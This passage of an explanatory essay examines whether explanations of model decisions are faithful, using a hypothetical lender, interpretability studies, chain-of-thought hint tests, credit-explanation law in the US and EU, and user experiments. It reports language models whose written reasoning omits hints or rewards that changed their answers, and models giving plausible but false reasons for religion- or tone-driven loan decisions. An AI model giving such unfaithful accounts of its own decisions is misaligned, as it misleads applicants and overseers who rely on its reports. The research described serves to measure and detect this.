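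To test whether a model uses a feature, testers can change that feature and hold everything else fixed. They also need to change features in combination, since a feature may matter only when another is present. If changing recorded race never changes the score, whatever the other features are, then the model doesn't use recorded race, even if its scores correlate perfectly with race. If outsiders could run COMPAS, this test would settle the dispute between ProPublica and its critics about what the program does with race as an input. It would not show whether other features act as stand-ins for race.

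Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this direct approach over general-purpose attributions, and they calculate how many queries it can take. Suppose we want to know whether a model's output changes by more than 1% when ten features each change by up to 5%, and assume the output never changes faster than the features do. About 20,000 queries would then detect such a change over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. A computer can easily run that many, but the number grows exponentially with the number of features. Some of the altered cases will also be impossible, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years of credit history, and the model's outputs for them may not matter.

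Another kind of test checks the explanation method rather than a single statement. Testers can apply the method to a model whose behaviour they already know, like the lender's formula, and see whether it recovers the interaction. They can also apply it to a network with random parameters, where it should find nothing of interest. They have to be clear about what counts as the right answer. In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026), the feature rankings from a new method had a correlation of 0.97 with the true rankings in artificial data, compared with 0.71 for SHAP. But those true rankings describe how the researchers generated the data, so a faithful explanation should disagree with them if the model has learned something else.

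*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* proposes a further check, which compares a method's explanations across a set of equally accurate models. If two models respond differently to a feature and the method gives the same account of both, it must be wrong about at least one of them. The usual tests require known answers or artificial data, or they look at one model at a time.

To reduce the risk of manipulation, someone other than the model's owner should run these tests on the system that makes the real decisions. The results hold only for the kinds of input the testers tried. The lender's published statement would have passed every test until the records software changed.

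## Whether a language model can say which features it used

Testers of the lender's network knew which two features to vary. Suppose the lender replaces the network with a language model that reads each application as free text, including a covering letter. There is no longer a fixed list of features. The model might respond to a missed payment, but also to the applicant's name, spelling, tone or a remark about her church. SHAP could assign a number to each word of the letter, but a formal tone usually comes from several words together.

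With a language model, the lender can also ask the model why it refused her. The model will give a fluent answer, perhaps that her debts are high for her income. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces the reader, and *faithful* if it correctly describes how the model reached its answer. Language models learn from many human explanations, so they can write a plausible one that has no connection to how they reached their answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave such an explanation when it described adding by the school method. Readers can judge whether an explanation is plausible from the text alone, but they need evidence about the model to judge whether it is faithful.

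### Asking a model for its weights

The simplest way to check a model's report is to arrange things so that the right answer is known. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They made up 100 choosers, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth was choosing a condo, for example, and Thor a refrigerator. The two options on offer always differed in the same five attributes, and a chooser preferred the option with the higher value of

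w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

where each x is an attribute, such as ceiling height, converted to a common scale, and each w is a weight drawn at random between −100 and 100. If Macbeth's weights were −80 for ceiling height and +20 for floor area, he would prefer a cramped condo with low ceilings to a large one with high ceilings, other things being equal.

The experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers fine-tuned each model, which means training it further, on 5,000 of these choices, 50 for each chooser. The weights themselves never appeared in the training data.
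2. They gave the model 50 new choices for each chooser and calculated which weights best fitted its decisions. These learned weights had a correlation of 0.84 with the intended ones for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relationship.
3. In separate conversations, they showed the model similar options and asked it to report only how heavily it was weighting each attribute. They averaged ten reports for each chooser.

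The model couldn't look back at its choices and infer the weights from them, because the conversations were separate. It also couldn't guess the weights from common sense, because they were random, so Macbeth was as likely to dislike high ceilings as to like them. As a further check, the researchers asked the original models the same questions, since those models had never seen the choices.

In a second round of fine-tuning, the models were trained on correct reports for half of the choosers and tested on the other half, and then the halves were swapped. The models were also tested on 100 new choosers whose preferences had not been part of their training, so they had to infer, for example, which cereal Jean Valjean would like.

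| Correlation between reported weights and the weights behind the choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, guessing the trained models' weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained models, before practice in reporting | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained models, after practice in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New choosers, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New choosers, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

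Comparing a model's reported weights with its actual weights directly tests a statement about which features it uses and how. A weight near zero means that the model doesn't use the feature. Otherwise, the sign gives the direction of the feature's effect and the size gives its strength. A report can be wrong about any of these. Plunkett and colleagues write that the highest correlation anyone has found between people's reported and actual weights is about 0.80.

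The correlations are less informative about any single weight. A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the learned weights, and 0.74 means about 55%. Correlation also ignores errors of scale, so a model that reported every weight at half its true size would still score 1. The choosers' preferences contained no interactions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model could report an interaction, such as a missed payment mattering more for people with a short history. Because the question named the five attributes, the models didn't have to identify which features of a free text had mattered.

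The results for new choosers suggest that practice taught the models something more general than the weights of particular characters. But those weights were not random, so a model that chooses by common sense could also use common sense to describe them, without any special knowledge of how it chose.

### Whether the report and the decision share a cause

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Learning to choose in a certain way may simply have taught them to describe themselves that way too. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, consider the experiment's controls strong but agree that the reports may come from stored self-knowledge. For introspection in the strong sense, they would want evidence that the model represents something about its own internal states, which accurate reports alone can't provide. However, *Emergent Introspective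 Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models' awareness of their learned tendencies comes at least partly from an introspective mechanism.

The lender needs to know whether the model's report would change if its decisions did, whether or not the report counts as introspection. Suppose the lender retrains the model, and it then penalises short histories more. If the report has the same cause as the decisions, it should change too. A memorised description would go out of date, as the lender's published statement did when the records software changed.

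Šekrst (2026) argues in *Who Put the I in AI?* that a model's statement about itself counts as evidence only if this kind of connection exists. She studies what small models say about consciousness and argues that trained denials are no better evidence than trained affirmations. The same reasoning applies to a lender's model whose developer has trained it to say "I do not consider religion."

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for the shared cause. They repeated the experiment on open Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Models of every size learned to choose well, but only the largest began to report its new weights accurately, and only late in training. Early in the training of one 32-billion-parameter model, its choices already correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its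 choices. Later in training, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. A model can therefore apply a rule well for some time before it can state it, so good decisions are little evidence that its explanations are accurate.

The researchers then built 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter, and estimated how much each part of the newly trained parameters contributed to choosing and to reporting. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern for both tasks, accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and inaccurate ones 0.08. To test this overlap by intervention, they switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured performance on the other. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect.

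This is good evidence that decisions and reports share a cause in many of the accurate models. But the scores of the two groups overlap, so it doesn't establish a shared cause in any particular model. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", a model that produces correct reports through a process unconnected to its decisions.

### Hints that the written reasoning omits

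Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. To test whether it accurately describes how a model chose its answer, researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

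*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this kind of test to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that cues such as a suggested answer systematically changed models' answers, while the models' explanations never mentioned the cues. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* used six kinds of hint. By Young's account, when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

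Young repeated the test with 498 questions on 12 open-weight reasoning models, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It was almost unrelated to model size but did depend on the hint.

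| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% |

These rates are higher than Anthropic's, but that doesn't show that models have become more honest. DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 74.8% in Young's test, but Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since, and the standard for an acknowledgement was looser. The standard greatly affects the rates. Young's main figures come from a language model that judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. By that measure, the reasoning acknowledged the professor in 53.9% of cases, compared with 97.3% under a second procedure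 that began by searching for key phrases. A model can easily mention a professor without admitting that the professor's opinion determined its answer.

By a rough keyword count, models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning traces and none of its answers. Young thinks the models suppress the acknowledgement, but a short answer would leave out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, an applicant who sees only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

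Hint tests show that a chain of thought can omit a feature that changed the answer. They don't provide a general error rate for explanations, because a tip from a hacked answer key is an unusual feature, and a model may be more or less likely to mention it than someone's income. They also check only for omissions, so a model that acknowledges the hint would pass even if it also listed five considerations that had no effect. As Plunkett and colleagues point out, these tests measure what models mention without being asked, whereas their own experiment measured what models can report when asked.

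### Features that belong to the case

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on decisions about loans, job applications and university admissions, without planting a hint about the answer. A language model read a sample of the cases and suggested features that might affect the decisions. The researchers then compared the tested models' decisions on pairs of applications written to differ in one such feature.

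One pair of applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other, but its reasoning never cited religion. In the rejection, it wrote that the applicant's debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable problem. In the approval, it wrote that his creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Both explanations are plausible, and a reader who saw only one would have no reason to doubt it.

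Over 2,500 applications, this model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision changed, the model cited religion only 12.4% of the time. Two of Google's Gemma models favoured applications in a formal tone by 3.3 and 4.4 points, also mostly without mentioning tone. These differences are net, so changes in opposite directions cancel out and the feature may have affected more people than they suggest. But each version of an application got only one response, and a model's answers can vary from run to run. The evidence is therefore stronger for a global statement about the model than for a local one about this applicant.

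The researchers also used a broad definition of citing a feature. If a model wrote that religion was "not a factor", they counted religion as cited. That statement would be false if religion did change the decision, so the study probably undercounts unfaithful accounts. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes something similar in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. In one task, the model estimated a number that could fall on the good or the bad side of a threshold. Its reasoning almost always expressed an intention to be unbiased, for instance by ignoring the threshold, but the paper concludes that the model's values silently shape its answers.

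Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for causes in a much wider range of behaviour. Their system searches a model's responses for something unexpected, edits the prompt in several ways and samples up to 30 new responses to each version. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code that produces random numbers, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigators renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it gave the wrong range in only 1 of 30. The error depended on one feature of the code, the parameter names, which suggested a range that the arithmetic didn't produce.

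They then trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved, including on kinds of prompt they hadn't been trained on. But when two models were each trained on data about both, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The training had taught them facts about a model's behaviour that another model could learn equally well. Training them to write open-ended explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict the behaviour, but misled strong ones with confident claims that were often wrong.

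### Putting activations into words

A model's own account may be unfaithful, so another model could try to read its *activations*, the lists of numbers that a network computes as it processes a text. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a language model that takes in another model's activations and answers questions about them. Researchers train it on questions whose answers they know, such as what instructions the other model had received, and then test it on information that the input text doesn't contain. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) argues that such answers also need an estimate of how likely they are to be right.

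*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) presents a method that doesn't need known answers. The method starts with two copies of the model being studied. One copy is trained to write a description of an activation, and the other is trained to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation close to the original, on the idea that a description which allows this must contain much of the same information. The pairs scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect.

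In one of the team's examples, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a calculating tool. The correct answer was 491, but the team had rigged the tool to return 492. The model gave 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. The team also traced the model's internal features, as in the addition study, and found the same thing.

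A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. The descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model has just read. Claims are more reliable when they describe the text's general theme rather than specific details, and when they recur across neighbouring words. Deleting a true claim usually harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each claim separately on whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it.

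Other researchers have changed the training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, had the second model predict a range of activations that would fit the description instead of a single one, which slowed the growth of false claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, penalised false claims directly. Doing so briefly at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but doing so throughout made them vague and hedging.

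Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether the descriptions reveal which features a model used. They showed Qwen3-8B thirty questions with a mark next to the right answer, followed by one with the mark next to a wrong answer. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to check whether it had caused the error. A second model then predicted the result of this check from a description of the activation. Its success rate rose early in training and then stopped improving, even with changes to the method that helped on most other tests.

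Karvonen and colleagues asked a strong language model to predict which edits would change another model's behaviour, with access to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. For claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

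A likely reason is that a model can represent a feature without using it. If a loan application mentions a temple, the model's activations may well represent that the applicant is Hindu. A description of the activations that includes this would be true whether or not religion affected the decision. Such methods have done better when researchers had trained a model to hide something, such as a secret word, because a word that is in the activations but not in the text is easier to notice than a feature of an ordinary loan application.

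### What would settle the question

To test whether the lender's model can say which features it used, testers could compare its answer with the results of two experiments. They would first ask the model whether religion affected its decisions, in which direction and by how much. They would then add or remove the sentence about the temple in many applications, sampling several responses to each. Finally, they would alter the model's internal representation of the applicant's religion without changing the text. If the model's answer is faithful, both changes should move the approval rate in the stated direction and by roughly the stated amount, or have no effect if the model said religion made no difference.

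Each comparison makes up for a weakness in the others. Removing a sentence also makes the letter shorter and perhaps less personal, but a change inside the model leaves the wording unchanged. An internal change may affect something besides religion, so testers need to compare it with random changes of the same size. The model can be right about a single feature by luck, so they should ask about many features, including some they expect it to ignore.

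In a toy case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed both a model's prompt and its internal activity, and compared the effects with what the model volunteered. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a line of code in the prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. Without that line, the model always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The team then edited the description of one activation to say that even numbers were "penalised", and used a second copy of the model to turn this edit into a change in the model's activity. The model gave odd numbers more often, and a random change had a smaller effect. Both results indicate that the reward affected the model's answer, even though the model didn't mention it. They don't show what the model would have said if asked whether the reward mattered.

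The experiments with Macbeth and his condo are more encouraging. A model's stated weights matched its choices fairly well, and in Atkinson and colleagues' version the two often shared a cause. But the researchers had named the five attributes in advance. A lender's model would have to pick out the temple, the tone and the missed payment from a letter by itself, and get their weights right.

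## Whether feature statements serve the people affected

A true feature statement is useful to the refused applicant only if the lender gives it to her and she can act on it. Several laws in the United States and the European Union require lenders to give her something close to a feature statement, but the laws differ on how much she is entitled to know about how the algorithm used the features.

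### Principal reasons in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, require a US lender that turns someone down to give that person specific reasons, normally in a letter called an *adverse action notice*. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes what these notices contain. In practice, lenders list at most four reasons, and the official sample form offers phrases such as "length of employment" and "no credit file". Lenders must give the actual reasons and may not leave out a principal factor.

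These are reasons only in the law's sense of the word. "Length of employment" is a feature, and the lender doesn't have to defend using it. The lender doesn't even have to give the direction of its effect. Under the regulation's official interpretation, a creditor "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", so "length of residence" is as acceptable as "too short a period of residence". The refused applicant might therefore get this:

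> We are unable to approve your application. Our principal reasons are a missed payment on an earlier debt, and length of credit history.

With this notice she can check her records and might discover her old bank's mistake. But the notice doesn't help her decide whether to wait until her history reaches three years. A lender that used the model without an interaction, 10 + 35M + 25S, could send the same notice, even though waiting would be useless under that model.

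The official interpretation suggests two ways to find the principal reasons. A lender can compare the applicant, factor by factor, with people who only just passed or with all applicants. For the lender's model, these comparisons give different answers. The people who only just pass score 30, and all have a missed payment and a long history. Compared with them, the refused applicant falls short only in the length of her history. Compared with the average applicant, her missed payment counts for more, with a Shapley value of 34 compared with 14 for her short history. A lender that compared her only with people who just passed could leave the missed payment, which is the one false entry, out of the notice, and she would not hear about it. Barocas and colleagues note that it isn't clear whether firms use either method.

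In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, issued *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* on lenders whose algorithms are hard to explain. According to the summary in the law firm Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, lenders who used AI in any part of a credit decision still had to give the required notice. Another circular, in 2023, warned lenders not to tick a reason on the sample form if it wasn't the real one. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to *Withdrawn Guidance*, a list on its website, which still showed them as withdrawn in mid-2026.

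The agency called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", according to Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025). Consumer lawyers at the NCLC (2025), a US non-profit, explain how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court. The withdrawal did not change the statute or the regulation, and neither has an exception for models that are hard to explain. The lender must therefore still give the applicant the principal reasons for its decision, but it no longer has the agency's guidance on how to find them in a neural network.

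### "The procedure and principles actually applied"

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that a computer makes without meaningful human involvement and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Article 15(1)(h) lets people subject to such decisions ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years lawyers disagreed about whether this meant an explanation of the particular decision or only a general description of the system.

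The case that settled much of this began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had told her too little. A second court had to enforce that decision but didn't know what the company should tell her, so it asked the EU's highest court, the CJEU.

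The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, that she can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to obtain the result (quoted by datenschutz notizen, a German data protection site). The IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, stresses that she must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used. The judges held that the explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. They suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result.

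So the court rejected the printout of parameters as an explanation, however complete it is. Network A's formula, with its ReLU term, would fail for the same reason. But the words "actually applied" also seem to rule out convenient fictions. The surrogate 2.5 + 35M + 25S is concise and gives all the right decisions, yet no lender in the example applies it. A notice that meets both demands might read:

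> A computer made this decision using two facts about you: a missed payment on an earlier debt, and a credit history shorter than three years. Each counts against an applicant, and they count much more together than separately. We refused your application because both apply to you. We would have accepted it without the missed payment, or with a credit history of three years or more.

Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*, doubts that anyone can meet such duties for a complex model. He argues that fully automated decisions should use models that people can read, because methods like SHAP and LIME only approximate what a model does. He is right to worry about a notice that contains SHAP values. But the last sentence of the notice above doesn't depend on any explanation method. However opaque the model is, the lender can change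 one entry in the application, run the model again and see what happens, though it is harder to find out which of a thousand entries to change.

Companies often answer such requests by claiming trade secrecy. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* summarises the ruling as saying that trade secrets may call for closed proceedings. The company can't decide for itself that its secrets outweigh her rights.

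Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this to SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit bureau, in four judgments in October 2026, which Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*. SCHUFA had sent each claimant a letter with a table of scores and, for each score, a risk rating for every type of data, such as past defaults, credit activity in the previous year and length of credit history. The claimants wanted to know how these ratings had produced the score. The court held that SCHUFA must explain this, including the rating and relative weight of every data type, whenever a company's decision to accept or reject someone as a customer really depended on the score. SCHUFA can't avoid this duty with a general appeal to business secrecy.

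None of the four has that explanation yet. SCHUFA won all four appeals, and a court in Dresden now has to check whether each score was decisive. The claimants also have to rewrite two parts of their requests that the judges found too vague. The judges questioned whether the right covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. A "type of data" can also contain many features, so someone who learns that recent credit activity counted heavily against her still doesn't know whether the cause was one credit card application or five.

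### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a separate right. Under *Article 86*, as published by the European Commission, a person affected by certain decisions can obtain from the organisation that uses an AI system "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies only if the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, as the trade association Leaseurope points out.

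This right is wider than the GDPR's in one respect. It applies when a person makes the decision on the basis of the system's output, so the lender couldn't avoid it by having a loan officer approve each refusal. It also gives way wherever other EU law already provides the same right, which is one reason why a contribution published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, expects it to remain in the GDPR's shadow. If a loan officer had signed the refusal, the notice might read:

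> A computer program gave your application a risk score of 70. Our policy is to refuse applications that score 40 or more. A loan officer checked that the program had used the correct form, but did not reconsider the score. The main elements of the decision were your missed payment, your short credit history, and the combination of the two.

The applicant would learn from this notice, but not from the other two, that the officer had not exercised any judgement of her own. That could matter a great deal if the applicant wants to appeal to someone who will.

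In December 2026, though, she can't demand this notice. The AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 has no later date of its own. But an amending law published in July 2026, whose progress the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* traces, postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify the Annex III systems as high-risk. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), a set of European Commission slides circulated when the delay was still a proposal, explains that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply, so nobody has to honour the Article 86 right yet.

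Some lenders may not have to provide Article 86 explanations even after that date. Under the European Union's amended text, the Act covers high-risk systems already in service before then only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities must make their systems comply by August 2030 regardless. But as the text is worded, a private lender that put Network A into service in 2026 and never changed its design would not owe an applicant an Article 86 explanation, even in 2031. The applicant could still rely on the GDPR, provided no loan officer played a real part in the decision.

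### Which change to suggest

Barocas and colleagues think notices of this kind hide choices the lender has made on the applicant's behalf. They examine principal reasons and counterfactual explanations. To produce a counterfactual explanation, computer scientists usually look for the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. Both kinds of explanation name a few features and withhold the rest, and Barocas and colleagues argue that such explanations are useful only under assumptions that lenders rarely examine.

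One assumption is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. Suppose a model uses income and length of employment, and an applicant learns that she needs to earn $5,000 more. If she takes a better-paid job, her length of employment drops to zero, and the lender may refuse her again. If she waits for a raise instead, her length of employment grows in the meantime, and she may need a smaller raise than she was told. In both cases, the explanation described the model accurately but gave her the wrong advice.

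Finding the smallest change also assumes that features have a common scale, so someone has to decide how many dollars of income equal one month of employment. A common solution is to measure each change against how much the feature varies in the data, but that doesn't measure how hard the change is for anyone to make.

The refused applicant shows how much this can matter. Removing either of her two features would reverse the refusal, so counting the features changed produces a tie. A program could break the tie by measuring each change in units of the feature's standard deviation, a common measure of how much a feature varies. 20% of applicants have a missed payment and 50% have a short history, so the standard deviations are 0.4 and 0.5. Removing the missed payment is a change of 1/0.4 = 2.5 units and lengthening the history is a change of 1/0.5 = 2 units, so the program would recommend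 the longer history, the smaller change.

It would recommend this to everyone who has both features, whatever their circumstances. This is excellent advice for someone with a credit history of two years and eleven months, but someone who opened her first account last month would have to wait almost three years. The refused applicant, whose old bank recorded a missed payment by mistake, could solve her problem with a letter. But if she reads only "With a longer credit history, we would have accepted you", she has no reason to check the payment record.

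Barocas and colleagues describe this as a difference between the two kinds of explanation. Counterfactuals are for getting a better result next time, and a person who receives one may never learn which other features weighed heavily against her. Principal reasons are meant to give her that information, but they often don't show what would help. The lender's model is small enough for one notice to serve both purposes, as the GDPR example does.

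That solution becomes impractical as the number of features grows. With thirty yes-or-no features, there are 30 ways to change one and 435 ways to change two, which is too many suggestions for an applicant to read. The lender could ask about her life to find out which suggestion suits her, but then it has to collect more private information to respect her autonomy. It could also choose for her, which Barocas and colleagues call paternalism at best. At worst, the lender could suggest whatever profits it most, such as building up a history with its own credit card. Pamuk has a similar worry about the power of whoever picks the counterfactual. Letting applicants explore every change themselves would remove that power, but it would also gradually reveal the model, which firms want to keep secret.

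Another problem is that the advice assumes the model will stay the same. Suppose the applicant waits two years for her history to reach three years, and meanwhile the lender lowers its threshold from 40 to 30. Her score is now 30, as promised, but the lender refuses her. A lender could honour its old advice for a fixed period, but none of the three notices commits it to that.

These are good objections to presenting one suggestion as *the* explanation. They are weaker objections to giving people any feature statement at all, since an applicant who knows nothing about the model is even more dependent on the lender. They also suggest that a notice for a large model should include the features that mattered most, whether or not the applicant can change them, so that she can catch errors and object to unfair criteria. Any suggestions for improvement should come separately, with the lender's assumptions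 about what she can change and how long it would take.

### Experiments with lay people

Researchers have mostly studied whether people can use such a notice by showing them a model's output, with or without an explanation, and measuring what they do next.

The usual benchmark is *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), in which Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues report four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. Most had help from a model that was a weighted sum of either two or eight features. Some saw the weights, while others saw only the features and the predicted price. Participants guessed each prediction before seeing it.

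The people who could see the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. Defenders of feature statements would hope for this result, though the statement was about as short as one can be. But they didn't follow the model's advice more closely than people who couldn't see the weights, and they were worse at correcting its large mistakes. For example, the model counted bathrooms in favour of a higher price, so it priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. People who couldn't see the weights were more likely to notice that something was wrong. The researchers suspected information overload, and when they drew attention to the unusual features in a later experiment, the disadvantage largely went away.

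Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, compared two ways of wording a feature statement. Their 127 volunteers had to predict the decisions of a simple system that judged whether drivers were over the legal alcohol limit. Some received counterfactual explanations ("if he had drunk less, he would have been under the limit") and others causal ones ("because he had drunk so much"). People with counterfactual explanations predicted better than people with no explanation, but no better than people with causal explanations. Yet participants were more satisfied with the counterfactual explanations and trusted them more. So a lender that asked customers which wording they preferred would learn little about which one they understood. Participants also found categories, such as yes or no, easier to understand than quantities, so feature statements may be easier to understand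 for a model with two yes-or-no features than for most real models.

Results are less encouraging on whether explanations help people rely on a model appropriately. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people do tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews, with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

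In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024), participants guessed people's occupations from short biographies with help from a model, and an explanation highlighted the words the model had used. When the highlighted words were obviously about gender, participants overruled the model more often, particularly when its guesses fitted gender stereotypes. When the highlighted words looked relevant to the job, participants went along with stereotyped mistakes. Neither kind of explanation helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

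This finding partly supports Zerilli's view that people can dismiss a decision once they learn it depended on something irrelevant. People did react to irrelevant features, but a reasonable-looking feature reassured them even when the answer was wrong, and most of a lender's features look reasonable. The finding also fits Selbst and Barocas's point that people use intuition to fill in a justification.

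People's background knowledge seems to affect how much they rely on an AI. In Dikmen and Burns's *The Effects of Domain Knowledge on Trust in Explainable AI and Task Performance* (2022), non-experts chose investments with an AI assistant in a simulation of peer-to-peer lending. Those who also had background knowledge that expert lenders had identified as useful relied less on the assistant when it was wrong, although their investments did no better overall. The effort needed to check an answer matters too. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking the AI's answer easier than solving the maze.

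Meta-analyses suggest that explanations do little to improve people's decisions. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, and that adding explanations made no significant difference. *The Effect of Explainable AI-Based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, Haag's 2025 meta-analysis of classification tasks, found that people did better with explained advice than with no advice, but that the explanations were not the main cause of the improvement. The type of explanation hardly mattered, but the measured benefit varied with a study's risk of bias.

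Almost all of these participants were, like the loan officer, making a decision with a model's help. The refused applicant has other tasks, such as finding a false record, deciding whether to wait or writing an appeal. The results on prediction probably apply to her, because she needs to know what the model would do with a changed application. The results on reliance mostly don't, because she doesn't choose whether the lender relies on its model. An experiment that gave refused applicants different notices and counted how many of them found a planted error in their records would test much more directly which notices help her.

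### Professionals and developers

Professionals know more about the cases than lay people do, so they should be better at noticing when a model uses the wrong features. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) by asking 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI advice, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Some of the AI models that then advised them were deliberately biased. For example, one diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps highlighting the parts of the X-ray behind the model's answer.

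| Advice | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 |

The heat maps should have exposed the biased models, because they highlighted parts of the image unrelated to the disease. But the difference between −11.3 and −9.1 was not statistically significant.

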